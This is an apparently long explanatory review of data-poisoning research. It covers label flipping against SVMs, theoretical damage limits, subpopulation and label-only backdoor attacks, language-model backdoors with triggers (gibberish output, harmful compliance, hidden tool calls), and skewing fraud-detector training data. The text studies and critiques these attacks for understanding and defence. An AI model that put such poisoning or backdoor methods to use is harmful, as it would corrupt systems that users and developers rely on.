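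ALFA had much less of an advantage against linear SVMs. In Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's figures for 200 examples, flipping the furthest points needed the fewest flips on four of the ten datasets, ALFA on another four, and the two tied on one. On the tenth, which contains DNA sequences, random flips needed slightly fewer than either. An attacker facing a linear SVM may therefore not need an optimiser, because mislabelling the most obvious examples works about as well. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other strategies with both kinds of SVM, but these figures don't support that for linear SVMs.

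*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) compared seven strategies for flipping labels on five public datasets, four of them among the ten above, with 500 training examples from each. When 20% of the labels were false, the four optimised attacks brought the error close to 50%, while random, nearest and furthest flips hardly reached 30%. The strongest attack builds sets of flips by repeatedly adding the flip that would do the most harm in combination with those already in the set. On artificial data with a curved boundary, it raised an RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 10% of the labels. It also took far more computing time than the others.

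These experiments probably overstate the danger to a working filter. They assume an attacker who knows all the training data and the learning method. The training sets were also tiny, and with an RBF kernel the share of labels ALFA needed to flip generally rose with their size. On one dataset of census records, it rose from 7.7% with 100 examples to 14.1% with 300. Some of the classifiers must have been weak even before the attack, because on one dataset of 100 examples, randomly flipping just 2.5% of the labels reduced the SVM to guessing.

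### The limit for any learner

Part of the harm comes from the learner, as the SVM on the line shows, and a better learner could avoid it. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), proved a limit on how much harm any learner can avoid. If an adversary controls a share m of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error below m/(1 − m).

Suppose an attacker wrote ten of the 100 messages in a training set. Ten of the 90 honest messages are newsletters of a certain kind, and the learner has no other evidence about whether such newsletters are spam. The attacker copies those ten newsletters and gives each the opposite label. The training set now contains ten copies labelled spam and ten labelled legitimate, and it would look the same whichever label were correct. The learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every such newsletter,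 which is 10/90 or about 11% of honest mail. In general, if the attacker controls a share m of the training set, the attack works on any group whose share p of the honest data satisfies (1 − m)p = m, which gives p = m/(1 − m).

An attacker who can choose which labels to flip can do more damage. He picks a group that makes up 20% of the data and flips half its labels, which is 10% of all labels. The learner again sees an even split, but now a wrong guess misclassifies the whole 20%, so the limit is 2m. In the last row of the first table, for example, flipping the labels of points 8 and 9 leaves points 6 to 9 with two labels of each kind, so the learner may misclassify four of the ten points after two flips. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues quote both limits but mistakenly apply m/(1 − m) to random noise. Kearns and Li studied malicious errors, whereas a learner with enough data can average out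 evenly spread random flips.

Actual damage may be smaller than these limits. The attacker needs a group of about the right size whose true class can't be determined from the rest of the data, and he has to know which group it is. Even then, the learner may guess the class correctly.

The damage may also be larger, because the limits describe the best possible learner and real learners often do much worse. With two of ten labels flipped, 2m is 40%, but the SVM above was wrong on 50%.

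### Which datasets resist

The damage also depends heavily on the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers. Instead of flipping existing labels, the attackers added three examples for every 100 clean ones and could give them any features within set bounds. The Kearns and Li limit for that ratio is exactly 3%.

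The four attacks usually did about equally well on a given dataset, but the datasets differed by a factor of more than ten. The table gives the results of the best attack on a linear SVM:

| Dataset | Error before attack (%) | Increase (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
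| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, borderline mail removed | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error rate before the attack did not protect a classifier. With borderline messages removed, the Enron classifier initially misclassified only 0.2% of its mail, but it lost the most accuracy.

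Suya and colleagues explain the differences by three properties of the data, measured along the direction in which the clean classifier separates the classes. Separation is the distance between the two class averages, spread is the standard deviation within each class, and the third property, labeled "reach" in the table, is the distance between the most extreme examples the attacker may submit. They proved that in a simplified one-dimensional case, the best attack puts all the poison at the two extremes, with the wrong labels. Flipping the furthest points is the same tactic, but an attacker who writes his own examples can put them further out than any real one.

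For linear classifiers in general, the damage has a proven upper limit. A poisoned classifier's error on clean data is at most L + ε·ℓ(reach), where L is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, ε is the number of poison examples per clean one, and ℓ(reach) is the clean classifier's loss on an example it gets wrong by the largest margin the input limits allow. This holds because training the poisoned classifier minimizes total loss on the combined data, so its total can't exceed the clean classifier's, which is at most this sum. L is small when the classes are compact and well separated, and ℓ(reach) is small when inputs are tightly bounded. Pixel brightness has a fixed maximum, for example, while an email can repeat a word many times.

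The explanation fits the table, but the evidence for it is limited. It comes from only seven datasets, two of them versions of the same one, and Suya and colleagues say they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Adult fits only because they calculated its measures from the test examples that the clean classifier got right. When they removed extreme examples from Enron before training, separation relative to reach rose from 0.01 to 0.11, not far below the figure for MNIST's 4s and 9s, but poisoning still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. Separation relative to spread stayed at 1.18, so the overlap between spam and legitimate mail may matter more than the attacker's reach.

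### Neural networks are harder to degrade

Most of these attacks rely on the victim's loss being convex, as an SVM's is, so that training has a single solution the attacker can predict. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to have one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) reports that label flips like those of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov are weak against deep networks and often fail. In its review of attacks, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes one designed for neural networks that lowered their accuracy by less than 1%.

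Attacks on large networks are limited partly by computing time. Many older methods craft poison examples one at a time and work out how each would change the trained model, which takes too long for a large network. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce tens of thousands of poison examples at once, using estimates of how the victim's weights would respond. They found this much more effective than earlier attacks and at least ten times as fast. But a year later, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) still called the results of existing indiscriminate attacks "underwhelming". It examines which trained models an attacker could produce at all. For a given set of weights, it derives a threshold that largely determines how much poison would be needed and can be calculated without any training.

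More recent work shows that label flips can do serious damage if the attacker can watch training. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider a model trained in rounds on labelled examples from several participants. In each round, the server computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, by averaging over all the examples. The attacker sees the current weights and gradients and flips labels to turn the average as far as possible from the direction it would have without the flips.

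The search is much easier if the attacker looks only one round ahead, because each example contributes its own term to the average and the effects of the flips add up. The attacker can score every possible flip separately and make the highest-scoring ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that for logistic regression this is the best choice in any single round. They also tried the method on small neural networks and report that it did substantially more harm than random flips at the same rate, and that flipping 5% of labels can be enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

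They also separated the number of labels an attacker can reach from the number he flips. An attacker who can reach 50% of the labels and flips a tenth of them alters 5% of the total, and so does one who can reach only 5% and flips them all. The first can do more damage, as one would expect if the harm comes from choosing which labels to flip, since the second has no choice.

The earlier finding that networks resist flips fixed in advance still holds. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker chooses new labels to flip in every round with full knowledge of the model, whereas someone who tampers with a stored dataset must choose all the false labels before training begins. A spammer who reports mail to a filter that keeps retraining is somewhere in between. He can change his reports between updates, but he has to infer their effect from which of his messages get through.

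## Can a few wrong labels hide one class while overall accuracy stays normal?

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 traffic recordings, 30 of them of trucks, and a classifier gets 27 of the trucks right. An attacker then corrupts the training labels so that the retrained classifier misses every truck and classifies all other vehicles as before. It makes 27 more mistakes, so accuracy falls by 2.7 percentage points, for example from 95% to 92.3%. Even if the original classifier had recognised all 30 trucks, accuracy would have fallen by only 3 points.

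Let β be the share of the test set that belongs to the attacked class. Let r be the recall for that class before the attack, r′ the recall afterwards, and c the rise in the error rate on everything else. Then:

fall in accuracy = β(r − r′) + (1 − β)c

If c is zero, overall accuracy can't fall by more than β, the class's share. Targeted poisoning can therefore go unnoticed, especially when the class is rare, because losing it barely lowers overall accuracy.

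The bound assumes that c is zero. If the poisoned classifier also starts to confuse buses with cars, c is positive, and each point of c lowers accuracy by nearly a full point because 1 − β is close to 1. If c is negative, improvements on other classes can offset the loss completely. β is the class's share of the test set, not of the training set, so a designer who tested on equal numbers of six vehicle types could see accuracy fall by up to 16.7 points.

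The bound also assumes that the attacker hasn't corrupted the test labels.

A careful designer would probably notice a fall of 2.7 points, though, because the standard error is about 0.7 points with 1,000 test recordings and 95% accuracy. If a class made up only 0.3% of the test set, missing every example of it would lower accuracy by at most 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error.

### Forty-eight trucks

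Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, reports an attack that appears to do better than this arithmetic allows. He trained a small neural network to distinguish six kinds of vehicle, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84.4% of them of cars and 2.7% of trucks. He then relabelled 48 trucks as cars and retrained the network with three random seeds. The poisoned networks classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

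If the clean network had classified nearly all the trucks correctly, losing them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme's results don't show whether it had. He measures success as the share of test trucks that the poisoned network classifies as cars, which includes trucks that the clean network already got wrong. He reports this share as "≈0%" for the clean network, but a network that classified most trucks as buses would also score about zero, and he doesn't report the clean network's recall for trucks.

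Even the clean network wasn't very good at telling vehicles apart. It was right 87.6% of the time, only 3.2 points more than if it had always answered "car". If it got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. It may have recognised more of them and missed some cars, but its overall accuracy doesn't show that it could recognise a truck.

At least three explanations would reconcile the numbers. The clean network may have been putting trucks in some other wrong class. Or it may have recognised them, and the poisoned network made up for the loss on other vehicles. The reported percentages fit a test set with 39 trucks, so the poisoned network would have needed to gain about 37 recordings elsewhere. Or the "≈0%" may be wrong, and the clean network already called many trucks cars, a natural mistake after training mostly on cars. Dahme doesn't publish the per-class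 results that would show which explanation is right.

Dahme relabelled only 0.5% of all the recordings, but those 48 recordings were 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. He acknowledges that the small number of trucks partly explains the result.

Even 26% is a smaller share of false labels than one would expect to need. By the noisy-score formula, a classifier with plenty of data would still give an unmistakable truck a score of 0.74 for "truck". In a choice between truck and car, it would change its answer only for recordings whose true probability of being a truck was between 0.5 and about 0.68. Dahme attributes the result to the network having too few correctly labelled trucks left to learn from, about 134. If so, the shortage of trucks might have done much of the damage even without false labels. He could have checked this by deleting the 48 recordings instead of relabelling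 them, but he reports no such run.

There is also reason to doubt his result at 2%, the highest poisoning rate, where he lists 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. If that run left no truck labels, the network could not have learned the class, yet overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. In that case, unless the network improved on other vehicles, the network trained on clean labels can't have recognised more than about 45% of the trucks.

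So the experiment doesn't show that 48 false labels stopped the network from recognising a class it could recognise before. Dahme also claims that the class-share bound holds for any attack method, but it holds only for attacks that don't affect the other classes. His advice to track results for each class separately is sound, and reporting those results for his clean network would have resolved most of these questions.

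### Hiding a cluster inside a class

An attacker can hide a group that has no label of its own. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks on a subpopulation, which they define as a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. In a spam filter, this might be all the invoices from one kind of supplier. They measure an attack by its target damage, which is the rise in error on the subpopulation, and its collateral damage, which is the rise in error on everything else. These measures match the two terms of the formula above.

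The attacker can add examples to the training set but can't see the rest of it, and he doesn't alter the inputs the classifier receives after training. He has a separate sample of similar data. He either picks a group by known features, such as age, or trains his own network and looks for clusters in how it represents the inputs. He then adds examples from the chosen group to the training set, all with the same wrong label.

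The table shows the results when the attacker added about as many false examples as the group had true ones. Damage is in percentage points, and each row averages the five worst-hit clusters:

| Task | Clean training examples | False examples added | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 25,000 | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace) | 7,000 | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
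| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 12,500 | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the poison was about 0.7% of the training set. If the cluster made up the same share of the test set, a 61.6-point drop in accuracy on it would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point. The collateral damage outside the cluster lowered it by more than that, and the difference was larger on the face images. Part of this damage may be ordinary variation between training runs, since it was slightly negative in one of the smaller text models. Either way, a designer who noticed the fall in accuracy would find most of the new errors outside the group the attacker targeted.

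These figures are for the five most vulnerable of about a hundred clusters, chosen after the test. They partly reflect luck, so an attacker targeting one particular cluster should expect less damage. When the attacker built the clusters with a different kind of network from the victim's, target damage on CIFAR-10 was only about 16 points.

Attacks usually did less damage to groups picked by their features than to clusters, but the damage could still be serious. In predicting from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% after the attacker added two false examples for every true one. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks that alter features as well as labels on the same dataset, and still found large differences between groups.

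A group is easier to attack when its members are similar. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with an existing attack called Witches' Brew, which makes small changes to training images so that the model misclassifies a fixed list of targets. With 500 altered images and 30 targets, the attack succeeded on 13.4% of the targets when they all came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they were random members of one class.

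They also proved that some learners can't resist such attacks. Suppose the data contains k separate groups, and the learner decides how to classify each group from that group's examples alone. The smallest group has at most n/k of the n training examples. An attacker who adds the same number with the opposite label creates the even split that Kearns and Li used for their limit, so the learner can only guess that group's label. With 10,000 messages in 100 groups, 100 false examples are enough.

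Real networks apply what they learn from one group to others, so the theorem may not describe them well. In the experiments, no group fell to zero accuracy even when false examples outnumbered true ones by two to one. The proof also covers only automatic defences, and a person who knew what the group was could check its labels.

### A backdoor made only of labels

A backdoor is even harder to detect from overall accuracy, because an ordinary test set contains no inputs with the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer planted their backdoor by altering training images as well as labels. Someone who controls only the labels can't alter the images, but may still be able to create a backdoor.

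Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. In their method, FLIP, the attacker first backdoors a practice model in the usual way, with triggers in the images, and records how its weights change during training. He then searches for labels on the clean images that would push a model's weights in nearly the same directions, and keeps the false labels that the search favours most strongly. The victim trains on the untouched images with these labels and ends up with a similar model that also responds to the trigger.

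Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and a standard image network. The aim was to make the network classify trucks as deer whenever a trigger was present. They tried three triggers: a faint wave pattern across the whole image, small patches in the four corners, and a change to three pixels. The clean accuracy below is for the wave pattern, and the last three columns give the share of triggered trucks that the network called deer, all in per cent:

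| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy | Wave pattern | Corner patches | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 92.3 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 92.1 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 91.7 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 |

With the corner patches, 300 false labels, or 0.6% of the training set, gave the attacker almost complete control. The three-pixel trigger never worked well. Results also varied between networks. With the wave pattern and 1,500 flips, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time on VGG, an older design.

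No training image contains the trigger, so it isn't obvious why FLIP works. To test whether it picks images that resemble the trigger, Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the images whose pixels best matched the wave pattern. This did no better than flipping the labels of random trucks, and both methods needed roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP. FLIP seems to work through the combined effect of many false labels on the network's weights, and through features that the network computes, which may look nothing like the trigger to a person.

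Dey and Islam's (2026) reproduction in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* supports the result for the wave pattern. With 1,500 flipped labels, they measured 99.7% success, while clean accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. With a corner patch they measured only 32.4% success, but they used one patch instead of four, so this isn't a failed replication. The attack leaves the images unchanged, so an audit of the training data can detect it only through the labels.

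Dey and Islam counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 images with flipped labels. That is about 26% of the 5,000 trucks in the training set, the same share of a class that Dahme relabelled. Overall accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Trucks are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so truck recall fell by at most 31 points, unless other classes improved. The network still recognised most ordinary trucks. The two experiments differ in many ways, but this result adds to the doubt that mislabelling a quarter of a class is enough to erase it.

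The same attack works when the labels come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new "student" network on clean images, using an existing "teacher" network's scores as labels. When Jha and colleagues chose the teacher's scores with a variant of FLIP, the student learned the backdoor. Distillation had looked like a defence because ordinary backdoors didn't carry over. One that worked on 99.9% of triggered images in the teacher worked on 0.2% in the student.

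### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

In the earlier sales-phrase example, a spammer's 100 false reports lowered a phrase's score from 0.90 to 0.45. If the filter's owner collects ten times as much mail, the phrase will appear in about 1,000 honestly labeled messages, 900 of them spam. The same 100 false reports then lower the score only to 900/1,100, or 0.82, because they make up a smaller share of the messages containing the phrase.

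Now suppose the false reports are all about messages containing a made-up word that nobody else uses. Even ten times as much honest mail would include no messages with that word, so the filter could still learn about it only from the spammer's labels. A backdoor trigger is usually like this word, so the number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their share of the training set.

The best-known evidence for this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, so larger models were trained on more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger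 phrase and a long run of random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and this more than 20-fold difference had little effect on the outcome.

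The pattern held in their smaller experiments too. When they made a model switch from English to German after a trigger and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

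But 250 isn't a universal number. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model with about four billion weights, in which the backdoor was a hidden call to an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples were 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Count mattered more than share here too, but the count needed was several times higher. Clean data still mattered because it taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, and the backdoor stopped being hidden if poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

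Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the gibberish backdoor simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

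In these experiments, the attackers wrote whole training examples, including the trigger, and the models produced text. None involved flipped labels in a spam filter or a fraud detector, so the figure of 250 doesn't indicate how many false reports would poison a classifier. The narrower finding, that clean data doesn't dilute poison about inputs it never contains, might still apply to classifiers.

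The sales-phrase arithmetic suggests that more data should help against attacks on inputs that occur naturally. A dataset ten times the size of Dahme's would include about 1,820 truck recordings for training, and 48 false labels would affect under 3% of them instead of 26%. This assumes that the attacker can change only a fixed number of labels. A corrupt annotator who handles a quarter of the truck recordings will still handle a quarter of them in the larger dataset.

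## What goes wrong when the labels are right but the mix of data is skewed?

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier in August to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the classifier predicts the disease in about 0.1% of new patients. In January the figure jumps to 5%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use this invented case to ask whether the classifier is still accurate and how many patients actually have pneumonia. They suspect the true share is above 5%, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare should underestimate it in doubtful cases, even if every training label was correct.

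### Three ways the mix can change

When the class prior changes, some classes become more common and others rarer, but each class looks the same as before. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift. For example, more people have pneumonia during an outbreak, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the labelling rule stays the same. The hospital might start treating older patients, whose X-rays show different findings, while each finding still indicates pneumonia with the same probability. The shift causes errors mainly when the inputs that have become common were rare in the training data. The usual fix is to give more weight in training to examples whose inputs are now more frequent.

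Concept drift is a change in the rule linking inputs to labels, so that the same input now has a different meaning. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that it happens in card payments because customers' habits and fraudsters' strategies change. A burst of small online purchases might suggest a stolen card one year and a popular new game the next.

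A change in the prior also changes how likely each class is for a given input. A patient whose only recorded symptom is a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic, even though the cough is no different. But because the inputs within each class still look the same, a formula can correct the scores exactly. No such formula exists for concept drift, so the designer needs new labels, which often arrive late for fraud.

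Designers can't always tell which form of skew they face. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with problems in which the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with problems in which the input causes the class. If an unobserved variable affects both the input and the class, neither description is exactly right.

### A useless detector that is 99.8% accurate

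A model that flags nothing looks even better on payments than on mail. If 0.2% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, the model is right 99.8% of the time. Suppose a better detector checks 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent. It catches 160 of the frauds and wrongly flags 400 genuine payments. With the 40 frauds it misses, it makes 440 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.56%, lower than that of the model that flags nothing.

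Training can produce the useless model without anyone intending it. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, write that standard algorithms that maximise overall accuracy tend to put every case in the majority class. With 499 genuine payments for each fraud, a payment is more likely than not to be fraudulent only if its features are over 499 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. Few payments are that suspicious, so even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities might flag almost nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

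Lowering the threshold for flagging a payment solves part of the problem. If a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and a check costs $2, any payment with more than a 1% chance of fraud is worth checking.

Many designers also undersample the training data, which means discarding majority-class examples at random until the classes are equal in size. A bank with 2,000 frauds and 998,000 genuine payments would keep all the frauds and only 2,000 of the genuine payments. This deliberately skews the data, so the classifier's scores then need correcting.

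### Correcting the score

The correction is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Bayes' theorem gives:

odds that this payment is fraud = odds of fraud overall × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the payment's features are among frauds divided by how common they are among genuine payments. It depends only on how features are distributed within each class, so a change in the prior doesn't affect it.

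In the balanced training set, the overall odds of fraud are 1 to 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 9. In the bank's real traffic the overall odds are 1 to 499, which makes the odds for this payment 9 to 499. The true probability of fraud is therefore 9/508, or about 1.8%. The general rule is:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (prior odds in use ÷ prior odds in training)

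| Score after balanced training | Odds from the score | Probability when 0.2% of payments are fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 16.6% |
| 0.998 | 499 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 66.7% |

If the bank blocked payments with a score of 0.9, it would turn away about 55 genuine customers for each fraud. Checking these payments would still make sense at the costs above, since their 1.8% chance of fraud is higher than the 1% needed to justify a check. The correction doesn't change the order of the payments, so a bank whose staff check the 100 highest scores each day doesn't need it.

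For more than two classes, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply each class's score by its share of the new data divided by its share of the training data, then rescale the results to add up to 1. They call the formula well known and say it assumes that the designer chose training examples by class alone. A bank that kept only the genuine payments its investigators had reviewed would break this assumption, because investigators review payments that look suspicious. The scores must also be calibrated, meaning close to the true probabilities for the training mix.

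Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive the same correction for undersampling. If s is the score and β is the fraction of genuine payments that the designer kept, the true probability is βs/(βs − s + 1). With β = 1/499 and s = 0.9, this again gives 1.8%. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes the uncorrected predictions as "severely biased".

Undersampling may improve ranking even if the correction undoes its effect on the scores. A tiny estimation error can put two payments with true probabilities of 0.1% and 0.4% in the wrong order. After balancing, their scores should be about 0.33 and 0.67, and an error of the same size would no longer reverse them. But training on far fewer examples makes the errors larger, and balancing squeezes high probabilities together.

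Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi ran a simulation with 1,000 training examples, 5% of them positive, and scored how closely the model's ranking of test cases matched the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. Balancing the data by undersampling raised the score from 0.30 to 0.75 at the 89% of test points where their theory predicted a benefit, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 at the others. When they undersampled less, until positives made up 10% of the data, the ranking at those other points got slightly worse. The theory's condition depends on each case's true probability, which a designer doesn't know, so the bank has to try the model with and without balancing and compare the results.

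### When nobody knows the new prior

The formula requires the new class prior, which in this case is this month's fraud rate, and a bank may not know it. The bank can estimate the rate from unlabelled payments if it knows how often its detector misclassifies fraudulent payments and how often it misclassifies legitimate ones.

Suppose the detector flags 80% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments. If q is the new share of fraud, then:

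share flagged = 0.8q + 0.01(1 − q)

When 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the detector flags 1.16% of them. If it now flags 1.79%, solving for the fraud rate q gives 1%. Alarms have risen by about half while frauds have risen fivefold, because most of the original alarms were false.

Saerens and colleagues treat this as the standard method and propose another, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the training prior and corrects every new case's score. The average of the corrected scores becomes the new estimate of the prior, and the cycle repeats until the estimate settles. They tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network that they had trained on 500 examples of each class. The test sets held 1,000 cases each, and the figures are averages of ten runs, in per cent:

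| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Error-rate estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 30 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| 70 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| 90 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

The EM correction recovered most of the lost accuracy, although its estimates of the prior were rough. Where the classes were unequal, both methods estimated shares too close to 50%. For the error-rate method, a likely reason is that Saerens and colleagues measured the network's errors on its own training data, where it makes fewer errors than on new data. All of these priors are far less extreme than fraud's. The 4.7-point error in the first row is more than twenty times the share of fraud in the bank's payments.

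Lipton and colleagues return to the error-rate method, but they measure the errors on labelled data that the classifier hasn't trained on. They also prove how fast the estimate improves as data accumulates, and they retrain the classifier instead of adjusting its scores, weighting each example by its class's new share of the data divided by its old share. Unlike the EM method, theirs doesn't need accurate scores. It works with a biased classifier as long as each class produces a distinct pattern of answers and every class in the new data also occurs in the training data.

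Even this method can fail when a class is rare. If the model flags nothing, its flag rate is zero whatever the fraud rate is, so the equation has no unique solution. Averaging the model's scores instead of counting its flags may still give a usable estimate.

The more serious weakness is that the method assumes each class still looks the same. Suppose fraud stays at 0.2%, but unusual Christmas shopping raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.63%. The detector again flags 1.79% of payments, and the method again estimates that fraud has risen fivefold. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the old data by the estimated class shares and testing whether its inputs then resemble the new ones. They also advise correcting only after a test has detected a shift, since a correction may damage a classifier that didn't need one.

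*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* splits each class into hidden subclasses and assumes only that each subclass, rather than the whole class, continues to look the same. Fraud might consist of stolen cards and hijacked accounts. If hijacked accounts become more common, fraud as a whole looks different, but each kind of fraud looks the same. The method estimates the new subclass shares from unlabelled data. It would still fail if fraudsters invented a third kind of fraud.

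### Skewing the mix on purpose

Suppose a bank's training data contain 200 payments in some merchant category, and 20 of them are fraudulent. An attacker opens accounts and makes 1,800 small, genuine payments in that category. He disputes none of them, so the bank correctly labels them all as legitimate. The category now has 20 frauds in 2,000 payments, so its fraud rate has fallen from 10% to 1%. If the bank only checks payments with a fraud risk above 5%, it stops checking this category, and the attacker can start using stolen cards there.

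The harmless watch message and the attack on SpamBayes both used only true labels. Even the 1% figure is accurate while the attacker keeps sending harmless messages, but it becomes wrong when he changes his behaviour.

He could reach roughly the same fraud rate in other ways if he had access to the bank's data:

| Method | Payments affected | Resulting fraud rate | False labels to find |
|---|---|---|---|
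| Add genuine payments | 1,800 | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 0 |
| Relabel frauds as legitimate | 18 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 18 |
| Delete frauds | 18 | 2 of 182 (1.1%) | 0 |

Lowering the fraud rate in the training data to 1% takes a hundred times as many examples by adding legitimate payments as by flipping labels. In general, the ratio is one divided by the target fraud rate, so the number of added payments needed rises steeply as the target approaches zero. But an attacker can add payments without access to the labels, using only accounts and some money. If he also controls the merchant, he gets most of the money back.

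The attack is harder against a flexible model. A decision tree could separate small payments from large ones and keep the estimated fraud risk for large payments in that category at about 10%. The attacker would then have to make genuine payments that resemble his planned frauds in amount and in any other feature the model uses.

Checking labels can't find this attack, because an auditor who investigated all 2,000 payments would find every label correct. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about clean-label attacks that alter features, which pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. Correcting for the overall class prior doesn't help either, because in a dataset of a million payments, the extra 1,800 lower the overall fraud rate only from 0.2% to 0.1996%.

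The attack is visible in the counts, because the category has suddenly grown tenfold. The bank could investigate that growth, or limit how many payments it trains on from any one account. If the 1,800 payments came from 30 accounts and the bank used at most five from each, it would train on 150 of them. The category's fraud rate would then be 20 in 350, or 5.7%. That is still above the threshold, but an attacker with more accounts could push the rate below it.

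Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that fraudsters can poison such systems. They argue that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly add enough payments to affect training, given how many banks process. This is convincing for the model as a whole but less so for a small category, where 1,800 payments can be 90% of the data. Their better objection may be that fraud detectors usually combine many payments to judge a customer's habits, so a batch of new accounts making small purchases may have little effect on how the model judges anyone else.

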